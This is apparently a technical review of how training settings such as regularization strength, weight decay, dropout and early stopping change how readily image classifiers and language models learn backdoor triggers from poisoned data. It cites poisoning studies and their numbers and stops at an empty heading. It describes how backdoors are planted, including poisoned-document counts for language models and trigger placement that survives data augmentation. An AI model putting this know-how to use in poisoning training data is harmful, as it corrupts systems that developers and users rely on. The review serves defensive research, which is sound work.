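# How training choices affect the learning of backdoor triggers in neural networks

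## What does it mean for a network to learn a trigger quickly or slowly?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a neural network. The network behaves as its developer intended on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that an attacker chose in advance. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data alone. Strangers often have the opportunity to do this because developers now gather much of that data from the open web or from outside contractors.

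Most research on backdoors studies which triggers work for an attacker and how well they hide. Developers also make dozens of decisions about how to train a network, from the size of each update to the random cropping of images, usually without considering attackers. These decisions may change how readily a network learns a trigger from the same tampered data. To test this, researchers need a way to compare how fast different networks learn a trigger. There are several such measures, and they do not always rank networks in the same order.

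### A patch and a phrase

The standard illustration comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers started with a network that recognizes American traffic signs and added doctored pictures to its training set. These pictures showed stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom, and were relabelled as speed-limit signs. After training, the network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the doctored pictures, so a routine check would have revealed little. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified their photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

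Here the yellow square is the trigger, "speed limit" is the target class, and each doctored picture is a poisoned example. The backdoor is the association the network learns between the square and the target class.

Language models can learn the same kind of rule. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch from English to German after a three-word phrase in mock Latin. The poisoned training texts continue in German after the phrase. A model with this backdoor writes ordinary English unless the prompt contains the phrase. The behaviour is convenient for experiments because it is harmless and a program can detect it.

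### False labels and correct labels

The doctored stop signs carry false labels, which anyone inspecting the training set could notice. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned image keeps the label a human would give it.

A network learns a trigger much more easily when the poisoned images are mislabeled than when their labels are correct. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested both cases in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. With false labels, 75 images bearing a small black-and-white pattern in one corner were enough to plant a backdoor. They then put the same pattern only on correctly labeled images of the target class. Even with 1,250 such images, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the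 ten possible target classes. A network can already recognize a bird by its wings and beak, so learning the pattern does little to improve its accuracy during training.

To strengthen the attack, the researchers made the poisoned images harder to recognize. Before adding the pattern, they altered the pixels slightly in a way designed to confuse a classifier but not a person. With this change, 75 correctly labelled images raised the success rate above 50% for half the classes. When the researchers removed the pattern from the poisoned images, the network's error on them stayed high throughout training, which is good evidence that it had been relying on the pattern. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks still generally need more poisoned images and succeed less often than attacks that use wrong labels. A training method that resists one kind of attack may therefore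 do little against the other.

### One step of training

A network contains a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training begins with a batch, a small random selection of training examples. The network makes a prediction for each, and a formula called the loss scores how far the predictions fall from the labels. The gradient then gives, for every weight, the direction and rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. The training program moves each weight a little the opposite way:

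new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The learning rate sets the size of each step, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and most optimizers that developers use are refinements of it.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Turner and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with batches of 50, or 100 epochs of 1,000 steps each. With 75 poisoned images in the training set, only about one batch in thirteen would contain a poisoned image, along with 49 clean ones. Over the whole run, though, the network would be trained on poisoned images about 7,500 times.

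A poisoned image starts out with a high loss because its label doesn't match its content. High loss generally means a large gradient, so poisoned images affect the weights more than their share of the training data would suggest. These images have little in common except the trigger, and the quickest way to reduce their loss is to associate the trigger with the target class. Once the network has learned this association, their loss falls and their gradients shrink.

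Most training choices affect the weight updates through which a network learns a trigger. A higher learning rate makes every update larger, including those computed from poisoned examples. Random cropping may remove the trigger from a training image. Some privacy methods cap how much any single example can contribute to an update. Although it is easy to give a plausible account of how each choice affects trigger learning, the size of the effect is hard to predict, and sometimes so is its direction.

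### Counting successes

Researchers measure the finished network's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs, and its attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test inputs for which it produces the attacker's chosen output. For the language-switching backdoor, Souly and colleagues define clean accuracy as the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model does not switch languages. They also measure near-trigger accuracy on prompts containing a phrase that looks similar to the trigger but should have no effect.

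The success rate can overstate how well a network has learned the trigger, because some triggered inputs would have received the target label anyway. Suppose a ten-class network is tested on 1,000 images, 100 from each class, and the attacker's target label is "bird". The network labels 940 of the unaltered images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. When the tester adds the trigger to all 1,000 images, the network labels 280 of them "bird".

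The network labels 280 of the 1,000 triggered images as birds, but 95 of those 280 really are birds. Excluding all 100 bird images gives a success rate of 185 out of 900, or 20.6%, instead of 28%. A second network, trained on the same data without the poison, might also mistake 27 of those 900 images for birds, which is 3%. The backdoor accounts for the remaining 17.6 percentage points.

Turner and colleagues build the first correction into their definition, as does *BITE* (2022), a paper on attacks against text classifiers. The second correction is rarer. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) proposes it for language models, after finding that under some inconspicuous attacks the trigger did not cause most of the misclassifications.

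None of this changes much for a backdoor that works 99% of the time, but it matters at low success rates, the rates a resistant training method would produce. *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (Abad, Xu and colleagues, 2023) averages over all triggered images, including those already in the target class. For small triggers in the middle of the picture, it reports success rates of around 10% for most networks on two ten-class datasets, which is about what a network with no backdoor would score.

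Any comparison of training methods has to report clean accuracy alongside the attack success rate, because a network that has learned nothing also has no backdoor.

### Three measures of acquisition

The most common way to measure how well a network has learned a backdoor is the attack success rate at the end of training. This is simple and measures what a user of the finished network would care about, but it saturates. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, found that a plain patch at a poisoning rate of 0.3% reached 100% success on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy equal to that of an unpoisoned network. When success is that high, a change in training could make the trigger considerably harder to learn without lowering the final rate.

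A second measure is the number of poisoned examples needed to reach a given success rate. Souly and colleagues used it in a brief experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that customers could train further on their own data. They used 1,000 training examples and varied both the learning rate and how many examples carried the German-switching trigger. At the highest learning rate, 20 poisoned examples raised the success rate above 80%, while at the lowest, a sixteenth of the highest, it took 90 examples.

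If they had tested only one dose, say 150 poisoned examples, both settings would probably have scored above 80%, and the learning rate would have looked unimportant. With 50, they would have seen a large gap. The two settings are equal or nearly equal on the first measure but differ more than fourfold on the second. Differences in dose alone could explain much of the apparent disagreement between backdoor studies, since studies that use many poisoned examples will tend to find that training choices hardly matter.

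The third measure is a slope: how fast the backdoor strengthens as exposure to poison increases. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, make exposure continuous by giving the poisoned examples an adjustable weight, β, in the quantity that training minimizes:

loss on clean examples + β × loss on poisoned examples + penalty for complexity

The weight β sets how much the poison counts in training, from not at all at β = 0 to in full at β = 1. Learning speed is based on how steeply the loss on triggered test inputs, scored against the attacker's label, changes with β at β = 0. This slope is rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A value near zero means that giving the poison a little weight barely affects the network, and higher values mean faster learning. In a toy demonstration, two classifiers both end up with the backdoor, but one learns it at a low β and the other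 only when β is close to 1.

Researchers can calculate this slope from the clean network, without retraining at every dose. The calculation assumes that the best weights shift smoothly as β grows, which is a safer assumption for simple classifiers than for deep networks. The slope also describes only the start of the curve, because it is measured at zero exposure. Souly and colleagues fitted their fine-tuning results with an S-shaped curve, in which the success rate stays close to zero for the first few poisoned examples, then climbs steeply and levels off. The early slope of such a curve would be little help in predicting where the climb comes. The loss is a better guide, since it can start to fall before any output changes.

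Exposure can mean the number of distinct poisoned examples or the total number of times the network sees them. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, the model saw each example once, so 20 poisoned examples meant 20 encounters. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the network saw each image many times, so 75 poisoned images meant thousands of encounters. The counts of 20 and 75 are therefore not directly comparable.

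### Resistance by accident and by design

Incidental resistance occurs when a training choice makes a trigger harder to learn, although the developer adopted it for another reason. For example, researchers devised differentially private training to stop a model from revealing individual records. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) notes that it also gives some resistance to poisoning, because it limits how much a few examples can affect the result. A deliberate defense, by contrast, is a change that a developer makes to prevent or remove backdoors, such as extra training on a small set of trusted data.

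The same technique can be an ordinary training choice or a defense, depending on why the developer uses it. The distinction is still useful, mainly because a developer who adds a procedure purely for protection has to weigh the protection against any loss of clean accuracy. Developers who already crop images at random to improve accuracy get any resistance to the trigger without that tradeoff.

Neither kind helps much if the attacker can easily work around it. An adaptive attacker knows the training method and designs the poisoned examples to suit it. For example, Turner and colleagues found that routine random flips and crops made their one-corner pattern almost useless. When they put the pattern in all four corners, where flips and crops could not hide it, the attack worked better than it had without the flips and crops. An attacker may not need inside information to do this, since many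 developers use the same published training recipes.

### Reading the evidence

Poisoning rates are often confusing because some papers give the number of poisoned examples as a share of the whole training set and others as a share of the target class. In the CIFAR-10 work, 75 images are 1.5% of one class and 0.15% of the dataset, and both conventions appear in the same paper. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines the two rates separately. On its dataset of flower photographs, poisoning 10% of one class amounts to between 1.7% and 2.5% of the whole, depending on the class. The number of poisoned examples is often the safest figure to use, especially since Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes.

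Evidence on training choices is also limited despite the many backdoor papers, because most experiments fix one training recipe and vary the attack. Abad and colleagues trained 10,800 backdoored networks, varying the size, position and color of the trigger and the poisoning rate. Nearly all used the same optimizer, and all were trained for the same number of epochs. Batch size varied only between datasets, to fit the hardware's memory, so its effect cannot be separated from that of the data. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks on four datasets, again with one standard recipe for training on poisoned images.

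In 2020, Truong and colleagues knew of no study that had tested whether the choice of optimizer affects backdoors. They also warned that results from different papers were not directly comparable because there was no common method of poisoning. But the first of these experiments had already hinted that training settings matter. When Gu and colleagues planted backdoors in a network that classifies handwritten digits, they sometimes had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge. They treated this only as another thing a malicious trainer was free to do.

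## Does stronger regularization make a model learn a trigger more slowly?

Regularization is any term or procedure in training that discourages complicated solutions. The most familiar form adds a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, so a weight becomes large only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty. Developers use it because models with smaller weights often perform better on new data. One would expect such a penalty to suppress a backdoor, which takes extra weight to encode and improves the fit on only a few training examples. This largely holds for simple classifiers, and the best evidence comes from the backdoor learning curves of Cinà and colleagues. Their evidence on deep networks is much weaker.

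### From the objective to the slope

Each point on a backdoor learning curve is the loss on triggered test inputs at one value of β, the importance given to the poisoned examples. Training finds the model's weights w by minimizing

L_clean(w) + β L_poison(w) + λ Ω(w)

The penalty Ω(w) is usually the sum of the squared weights. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts, so a large λ means strong regularization.

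At the best weights, the gradient of this whole expression is zero:

∇L_clean + β ∇L_poison + λ ∇Ω = 0

If β rises slightly, the weights have to shift to keep the gradient at zero. Differentiating the condition with respect to β gives the size of that shift:

∇L_poison + H (dw/dβ) = 0, so dw/dβ = −H⁻¹ ∇L_poison

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the objective. It measures how sharply the objective curves in each direction around its minimum. The chain rule then converts the shift in weights into a change in the loss on triggered test inputs:

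dL_test/dβ = −∇L_test · H⁻¹ ∇L_poison

Setting β to 0 gives the slope at the start of the curve. In this formula ∇L_poison is the push that the poisoned examples exert on the weights, and H⁻¹ determines how far the weights move in response. They move little where the objective curves sharply. A squared penalty adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction, so a larger λ means less movement for the same push. The proportional reduction is greatest in directions where the clean data supply little curvature of their own, such as a corner pixel that is blank in nearly every clean image. (λ also changes the clean model itself, and with it the two gradients, so the Hessian does not account for the whole effect.)

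The formula is closely related to influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang brought to machine learning. An influence function estimates how giving one training example more weight would change the loss on one test example. The slope is the sum of these influences over every pair of a poisoned training example and a triggered test input.

Cinà and colleagues rescale the slope with an arctangent:

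θ = −(2/π) arctan(dL_test/dβ)

On this scale, a raw slope of −1 becomes 0.5, −10 becomes 0.94 and −100 becomes 0.994. The differences between steep slopes almost disappear, which becomes a problem with deep networks.

### A model with one weight

An example made up for the purpose shows the effect of λ. Suppose only m poisoned examples contain the trigger, and a single weight w connects the trigger to the output. The attacker wants an output of 1. With squared loss, training minimizes

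β m (1 − w)² + λ w²

and the best weight is w = βm / (βm + λ). At w = 0 the trigger does nothing, and at w = 1 it produces the attacker's output in full. With ten poisoned examples, the weights are:

| Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| λ = 100 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With the weak penalty, the model has learned half of the backdoor when the poison has only a tenth of its full weight, whereas with the strong penalty it learns less than a tenth of the backdoor even at full weight. The loss on a triggered test input is (1 − w)², so the raw slopes at β = 0 are −20 for the weak penalty and −0.2 for the strong one, and the rescaled slopes are 0.97 and 0.13, respectively.

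A penalty this strong does not necessarily ruin the model's performance on clean inputs. Suppose a genuine feature, such as a wing, appears in 1,000 clean examples and has its own separate weight. By the same formula, its weight at λ = 100 is 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. The trigger's weight is then a tenth of the wing's, whereas at λ = 1 the two are nearly equal. As λ grows further, each weight becomes roughly proportional to the number of examples containing its feature, so the wing's weight approaches 100 times the trigger's. Features in real data overlap, so a real model may lose clean accuracy well before that point.

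### Digits, airplanes and frogs

Cinà and colleagues tested this on nine two-class tasks, each with 1,500 training images and 500 test images. Three tasks used handwritten digits from MNIST, three used CIFAR-10, and three used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In most runs they poisoned 10% of the training images. The trigger was a small random patch in the lower right corner for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a pattern laid over the whole image for Imagenette.

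The researchers trained three linear classifiers (logistic regression, ridge classification and a linear support vector machine, or SVM) and one that can draw curved boundaries, an SVM with a radial basis function kernel. They tried ten values of λ for each classifier, spanning at least a millionfold range for the linear ones and a thousandfold range for the kernel SVM. For the kernel SVM they also varied γ, which controls how quickly the influence of a training example fades with distance. A small γ gives a wide kernel and a smoother boundary. The digit classifiers took pixels as input, while the others used features from AlexNet, an older image network already trained on other pictures.

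The curves largely matched the one-weight model's predictions. Loss on triggered inputs fell faster with a smaller λ, more poison or a larger trigger. Loss on clean inputs hardly changed for classifiers flexible enough to learn both tasks. A smaller γ also flattened the curves, but λ had a larger effect.

In a 2021 workshop version of the work, Cinà and colleagues give attack success rates for a weaker and a stronger penalty:

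| Classifier | Digits 7 and 1, weaker | Digits 7 and 1, stronger | Airplane and frog, weaker | Airplane and frog, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 96% (λ = 0.01) | 28% (λ = 10) | 93% (λ = 0.1) | 42% (λ = 1,000) |
| Linear SVM | 96% (λ = 0.1) | 19% (λ = 100) | 92% (λ = 0.1) | 32% (λ = 10,000) |
| Ridge | 100% (λ = 1) | 3% (λ = 1,000) | 95% (λ = 100) | 27% (λ = 10,000) |

The values of λ are not comparable across classifiers because each uses a different loss, but the difference within each row is large. Clean accuracy stayed above 90% at every setting in that version's sweep except one kernel setting, where it fell to 75%. Over a range of settings, therefore, the classifier learns its real task and mostly fails to learn the trigger.

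How safe that range is depends on the task. On airplanes and frogs, attacks still succeeded 27% to 42% of the time under the stronger penalties, when ordinary errors would explain less than 10%. The 90% accuracy floor is also rather low for telling sevens from ones, because the task is easy and a developer might not accept losing several points. When the researchers doubled the width of the patch or made the overlay more visible, fewer settings combined high clean accuracy with low attack success.

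As β increased and the backdoor formed, the overall size of the weights in the linear classifiers grew. In a digit classifier, large new weights appeared in the corner where the trigger had been. This is direct evidence for the proposed mechanism, since the penalty acts on that growth. Kernel machines with a large γ and a small λ were already flexible enough to learn the trigger without their weights growing much.

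### A sentence that points the other way

In the preprint, Cinà and colleagues write that for linear classifiers the safe region "equals low-regularized classifiers", and they repeat this in the 2024 journal version. The statement contradicts their general conclusion. In the journal version, they also attribute the safe region to strong regularization and advise developers to regularize as much as they can while accuracy remains acceptable.

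The sentence is almost certainly a slip, because the success rates in the table show that all three linear classifiers were far more resistant at high λ. The same was true of the other digit and CIFAR-10 pairs in the workshop version. The slip probably comes from confusing λ with C, a setting often used to describe SVMs. C equals 1/λ, so a small C means strong regularization. The workshop text calls a small λ strong regularization, which is backwards under its own objective. Two captions in the journal version contain a similar reversal, with smaller values of λ for the "low-complexity" classifiers than for the "high-complexity" ones.

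### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A developer who wants to use this result has to choose λ without seeing the attack success rate. Computing the slope requires poisoned examples, so the developer would have to guess what the trigger looks like. Cinà and colleagues avoid this problem by recommending the strongest regularization that keeps clean accuracy acceptable. Citing Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, they add that this approach is attractive in practice because it adds no new components to the training pipeline.

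Another approach is to tune λ on a small set of trusted examples. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) describes the earlier literature on regularization and poisoning as mixed, and argues that regularization helps when λ is adjusted to the amount of poison. When λ was tuned this way, penalties on either the squares or the absolute values of the weights reduced the damage, and they did not hurt performance when there was no attack.

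That study concerned indiscriminate poisoning, in which the attacker tries to lower overall accuracy, and left targeted attacks to future work. Indiscriminate poisoning raises the error on trusted examples, so tuning λ on those examples can lead to a larger value. But a successful backdoor leaves the error almost unchanged on trusted examples without the trigger, so tuning on them would give little reason to choose a larger λ.

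### The strength and direction of the trigger

The one-weight model also explains why larger triggers shrink the safe range. Suppose the trigger has strength s instead of 1, both in training and at test time. Its effect on the output is then

βms² / (βms² + λ)

Doubling the trigger's strength, β, raises the model's output as much as quadrupling the number of poisoned examples, m. With m = 10, λ = 100 and β = 1, either change raises the output from 0.09 to 0.29.

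The weight itself, however, rises and then falls as the trigger gets stronger. It equals βms / (βms² + λ), and a very strong trigger needs only a small weight to produce the desired output. If the test-time trigger has a fixed strength, as a sticker on a real sign might, an attacker can therefore weaken the attack by making the training trigger too strong. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a broad family of regularized linear models. It also reports the effect in ResNet-18, a standard deep image network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison, with results averaged over 25 runs. Cinà and colleagues' finding that larger triggers are learned faster applies when the trigger grows in both training and testing.

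Flynn and colleagues also worked out how λ interacts with the clean data. For a trigger lying along a single direction of variation, the learned trigger weight has this quantity in its denominator:

λ + τ × (variance of the clean data along the trigger)

where τ is a positive number fixed by the rest of the problem. Natural variation and the penalty thus limit the trigger in the same way. The most effective triggers lie where clean images vary least, and there the penalty provides most of the restraint.

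Attack success depends on whether the trigger outweighs the evidence for the true class, though, and a larger λ shrinks the weight on that evidence too. For a weak trigger, squared loss and plentiful data, it follows from their formulas that the trigger's weight relative to the class weight is proportional to

(λ + a) / (λ + b)

Here b is the variance of the clean data along the trigger, and a combines the variance along the difference between the classes with how far apart the classes are. If a = 1 and b = 0.01, raising λ from 0.01 to 1 cuts this fraction from about 50 to 2. If a is still 1 but b = 4, the same change raises it from 0.25 to 0.4.

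A stronger penalty can therefore slightly favor a trigger that resembles ordinary variation in the data, such as an overall change in brightness. Such triggers work poorly to begin with, and a patch in a corner where the pixels vary little is the opposite case. Still, more regularization does not always weaken a backdoor, even in linear models.

### Deep networks

The slope formula is unstable for deep networks, so Cinà and colleagues estimated the slope by comparing networks trained at β = 0 and at a small positive β. They took ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, both pretrained on other images, and fine-tuned them on all ten Imagenette classes. The attacker labeled each triggered image with the class that follows its true class in the list.

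| Network | Epochs | Attack success, 5% poison | Attack success, 15% poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 41.6% | 88.0% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 52.6% | 88.9% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 72.0% | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 80.7% | 95.1% | 98.8% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, longer training raised attack success by about 11 percentage points in the smaller network and 9 in the larger. At 15%, the gain was less than one point in both. Network size mattered more than training length. After ten epochs at the 5% rate, attack success differed by 30 points between the two networks.

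The rescaled slopes are much less informative. Measured between β = 0 and β = 0.01, all eight were between 0.9955 and 0.9992, close to the maximum of 1. Undoing the arctangent makes the differences easier to see. For ResNet-18 at 5% poison, the loss on triggered inputs fell by about 1.4 from β = 0 to β = 0.01 after ten epochs of training, and by about 4.5 after fifty. These are roughly a fifth and a half of the total fall by β = 1. The longer run therefore learned the trigger at a lower dose, even though the rescaled slopes were nearly the same (0.9955 after ten epochs and 0.9986 after fifty).

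Cinà and colleagues treat both longer training and larger networks as greater complexity, and so take these results as support for regularization, which is a large inference. Training for fifty epochs instead of ten gives a network five times as many exposures to each poisoned image, and this alone could strengthen the backdoor. ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 differ in depth and starting features as well as in number of weights. The researchers did not vary weight decay, the usual counterpart of λ in deep networks, so these results do not test whether a stronger penalty would make a network learn the trigger more slowly.

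*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) analyzes kernel regression as a model of very wide networks, using a different penalty, which discourages sharp changes in the loss when the input changes. This penalty provably weakens backdoors but unavoidably reduces the model's capacity to fit its data. Cinà and colleagues, however, describe the drop in accuracy from well-chosen regularization as negligible. Both can be true, since a model may have more capacity than it needs on an easy two-class task but need all of it on a harder one.

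Simple models may also make backdoors look harder to plant than they are. Linear and kernel models fit weights to fixed features, but a deep network also learns its features and may learn one that detects the trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares the two cases in a model small enough to solve exactly. With fixed features, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same attack success, which is the same tradeoff as in the one-weight model. With a learned feature, the trigger needs to be only about three times as strong.

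The exact solution assumes that the learned feature aligns perfectly with the trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained every part of the model by gradient descent, the alignment reached 60% to 95% of its maximum. They also trained neural networks on synthetic data and three image datasets, and the networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning rate tested.

The classifiers in Cinà and colleagues' two-class photograph experiments could not adapt their AlexNet features to the trigger, so those experiments probably show a wider safe range than a fully trained network would have. How much wider is unknown, because the equations of Seddik and Seddik contain no penalty on the weights. A penalty might keep a network from forming a trigger detector, or it might have little effect on a detector that needs only small weights.

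## What do weight decay, dropout and early stopping do in deep networks?

Developers usually train deep networks with some regularization, most often weight decay, dropout or early stopping. There is a plausible argument that each should hinder the learning of a backdoor, but direct tests are scarce. A few experiments vary weight decay, several are relevant to early stopping, and apparently none varies dropout during training on poisoned data.

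### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In plain SGD this is equivalent to a penalty on the squared weights:

new weight = (1 − learning rate × decay) × old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, a weight that receives no gradient halves in about 14,000 updates, or about 35 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128.

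Weight decay shrinks every weight at each update, and gradients from the training images counteract it. Nearly every batch contains ordinary images that help maintain the weights used to classify them, but only poisoned images maintain a weight used solely for the trigger. To hold such a weight at 1 against a decay of 0.0005, the poisoned images must contribute an average gradient of 0.0005 per update. If 1% of the training images are poisoned, each must contribute 0.05 on average, which is possible even if the network's error on each image is small. If 0.1% are poisoned, each must contribute 0.5, so the network must still be making large errors on them. Weight decay should therefore matter most when few images are poisoned. It should also matter once training continues without poisoned images, because nothing then counteracts the decay of the trigger's weight.

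Deep networks can avoid some of the weight decay penalty by spreading a trigger detector over many small weights. Many also contain normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network, so shrinking all of a layer's weights together may not change the network's output.

The most direct test is in *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025). In federated learning, many clients train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages their updates. Lachnit and Karame trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. The attack began after 1,000 rounds of training and lasted 200, and honest training then continued for another 4,000. They tried four published attacks and raised the honest clients' weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001. The table shows how much this reduced the highest attack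 success and the backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack for which success stays above 50%.

| Attack | Fall in success during the attack | Fall in success afterwards | Fall in lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 1.8 points | 35.1 points | 96% |
| Chameleon | 4.7 points | 3.5 points | 70% |
| DarkFed | 14.5 points | 1.1 points | 100% |
| FCBA | 9.9 points | 11.9 points | 62% |

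Success rates for Chameleon and DarkFed were already below 15% after the attack, so they could not fall much further. Clean accuracy dropped by at most 2.4 points, except under FCBA, where the drop reached 6.2 points. In a regression across all their experiments, Lachnit and Karame found no significant link between weight decay and attack success during the attack (p = 0.60), but a clear one afterwards (p = 0.003).

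This fits the prediction that weight decay acts mainly after the poisoning stops. It is less useful to a developer who trains on one fixed dataset, because the poisoned examples stay in the data until training ends. Malicious clients also control their own training settings, which an attacker who only tampers with data cannot do. The researchers' final recommended configuration leaves weight decay at 0.0005, the value most earlier papers used.

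For ordinary training, the closest evidence is a broad search over training settings by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*. They trained hundreds of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a trigger covering 5% of the image, which they designed to be easier to learn than any realistic one. They estimated how much of the variation in attack success each setting accounted for. Weight decay and the learning-rate schedule scored lowest, at 0.01 each. The learning rate and batch size scored 0.05 each, and momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, scored 0.07.

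That low score may be due more to the design of the search than to weight decay itself. The networks trained for only ten epochs, and the decay values were sampled evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0000001 to 0.001. In the middle of that range, with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128, a weight that received no gradient would shrink by about 0.4% over the run. Even at the top of the range, it would shrink by only a third.

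Other studies examine the squared penalty, often called L2 regularization, under indiscriminate poisoning, which involves no trigger. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and Spencer, 2020) found that the penalty made classifiers more stable, and that the best strength rose with the share of poisoned data. A follow-up on logistic regression, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021), argued that earlier studies had underrated the penalty by holding its strength fixed. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* extended the approach to neural networks. None of these results establishes that L2 regularization slows the learning of a trigger.

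### Dropout

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step and leaves them all on at test time. If a single unit detects the trigger and the dropout rate is 50%, that unit is off half the times the network trains on a poisoned example. The loss is high at those times, so the gradient pushes other units to detect the trigger too. With five such units, all of them are off at once only about 3% of the time.

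Dropout might therefore slow the learning of a trigger, or it might produce a backdoor with several redundant copies that is harder to remove. Settling which effect is larger would take an experiment that varies the dropout rate in training and reports attack success, and none appears to have been published. In a side experiment on FashionMNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov searched over combinations of dropout, activation function and layer shape. The best combination raised the number of poisoned images needed for a working backdoor from about 17 to 115, while clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.1%. They did not report how much of this came from dropout.

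*BeniFul* (2024) tested dropout applied after training. It randomly removed outputs from a late block of layers in backdoored ResNet-34 networks trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. Removing 95% of the outputs reduced clean accuracy from 79.5% to 33.4%, but three different backdoors still worked 91% to 94% of the time.

The paper interprets this as a sign that the backdoor uses sparse features. Redundancy seems a better explanation, since a detector that relied on a handful of outputs would rarely survive such a loss. If any one output in a group could trigger the backdoor, the group would need about 55 outputs to survive 94% of the time. The trigger pathway in these networks was therefore probably not narrow to begin with. It remains unknown how dropout during training would have changed it.

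### Four less common regularizers

Truong and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison of regularizers, but it did not include weight decay or dropout. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet on photographs of five kinds of flower. The trigger was a small black square, and poisoned images replaced 10% of the target class. For each method, they trained 50 networks, ten per target class, and kept all other settings the same.

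Two of the methods act on the distances between images in the network's last hidden layer. Contrastive loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Soft nearest neighbors loss gives most weight to the images in the batch that lie closest to each other. Logit squeezing penalizes large raw class scores, which discourages very confident predictions. Manifold mixup trains the network on weighted averages of two images' hidden representations and averages their labels in the same proportions.

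Without any of these methods, attack success averaged 82%. Soft nearest neighbors loss cut it to 51%, while contrastive loss and logit squeezing reduced it less. Manifold mixup gave no clear protection. All the methods except manifold mixup lowered clean accuracy, though Truong and colleagues call the drops marginal. The largest drop came from contrastive loss when roses were the target class.

A cut of 31 points over 50 runs is substantial, but results with soft nearest neighbors loss also varied far more between runs than results with the other methods. Baseline attack success is noisy too: it averaged 75% for the same network, dataset and trigger in another of the paper's experiments, which had only five runs. It is also unclear why the method works. The formula printed in the paper rewards the network when an image's neighbors belong to other classes, whereas the usual version rewards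 neighbors of the same class. Even a 51% attack success rate would be a serious vulnerability in a deployed classifier.

### Early stopping and the order of learning

Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. It can prevent a backdoor only if the network learns its task before it learns the trigger. Zhu, Qin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Li and colleagues that found the reverse in image networks, where the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones in the first few epochs. Stopping such a network early would keep the backdoor and leave the task only partly learned.

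The order may also depend on how much of the training data is poisoned. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defense that adds a side branch to the network to absorb the backdoor. The branch captured the backdoor faster as the poisoning rate rose. At a rate of 1%, the researchers found two common backdoors harder to distinguish from easily learned parts of the real task.

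Another weakness of the usual stopping rule is that it tracks accuracy, which a backdoor hardly affects. In Seddik and Seddik's exactly solvable model, poisoning a small fraction π of one class changes clean accuracy only in proportion to π², so reducing π tenfold makes the change a hundred times smaller.

Truong and colleagues used early stopping in all their main experiments, ending training after five epochs without improvement. ResNet-50 stopped after about 15 epochs on average, yet the black square trigger still succeeded 75% of the time on the flower photographs and 74% on CIFAR-10. They ran no comparison without early stopping, so it may have helped a little, but it did not prevent the backdoor.

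### Moderate fitting in language models

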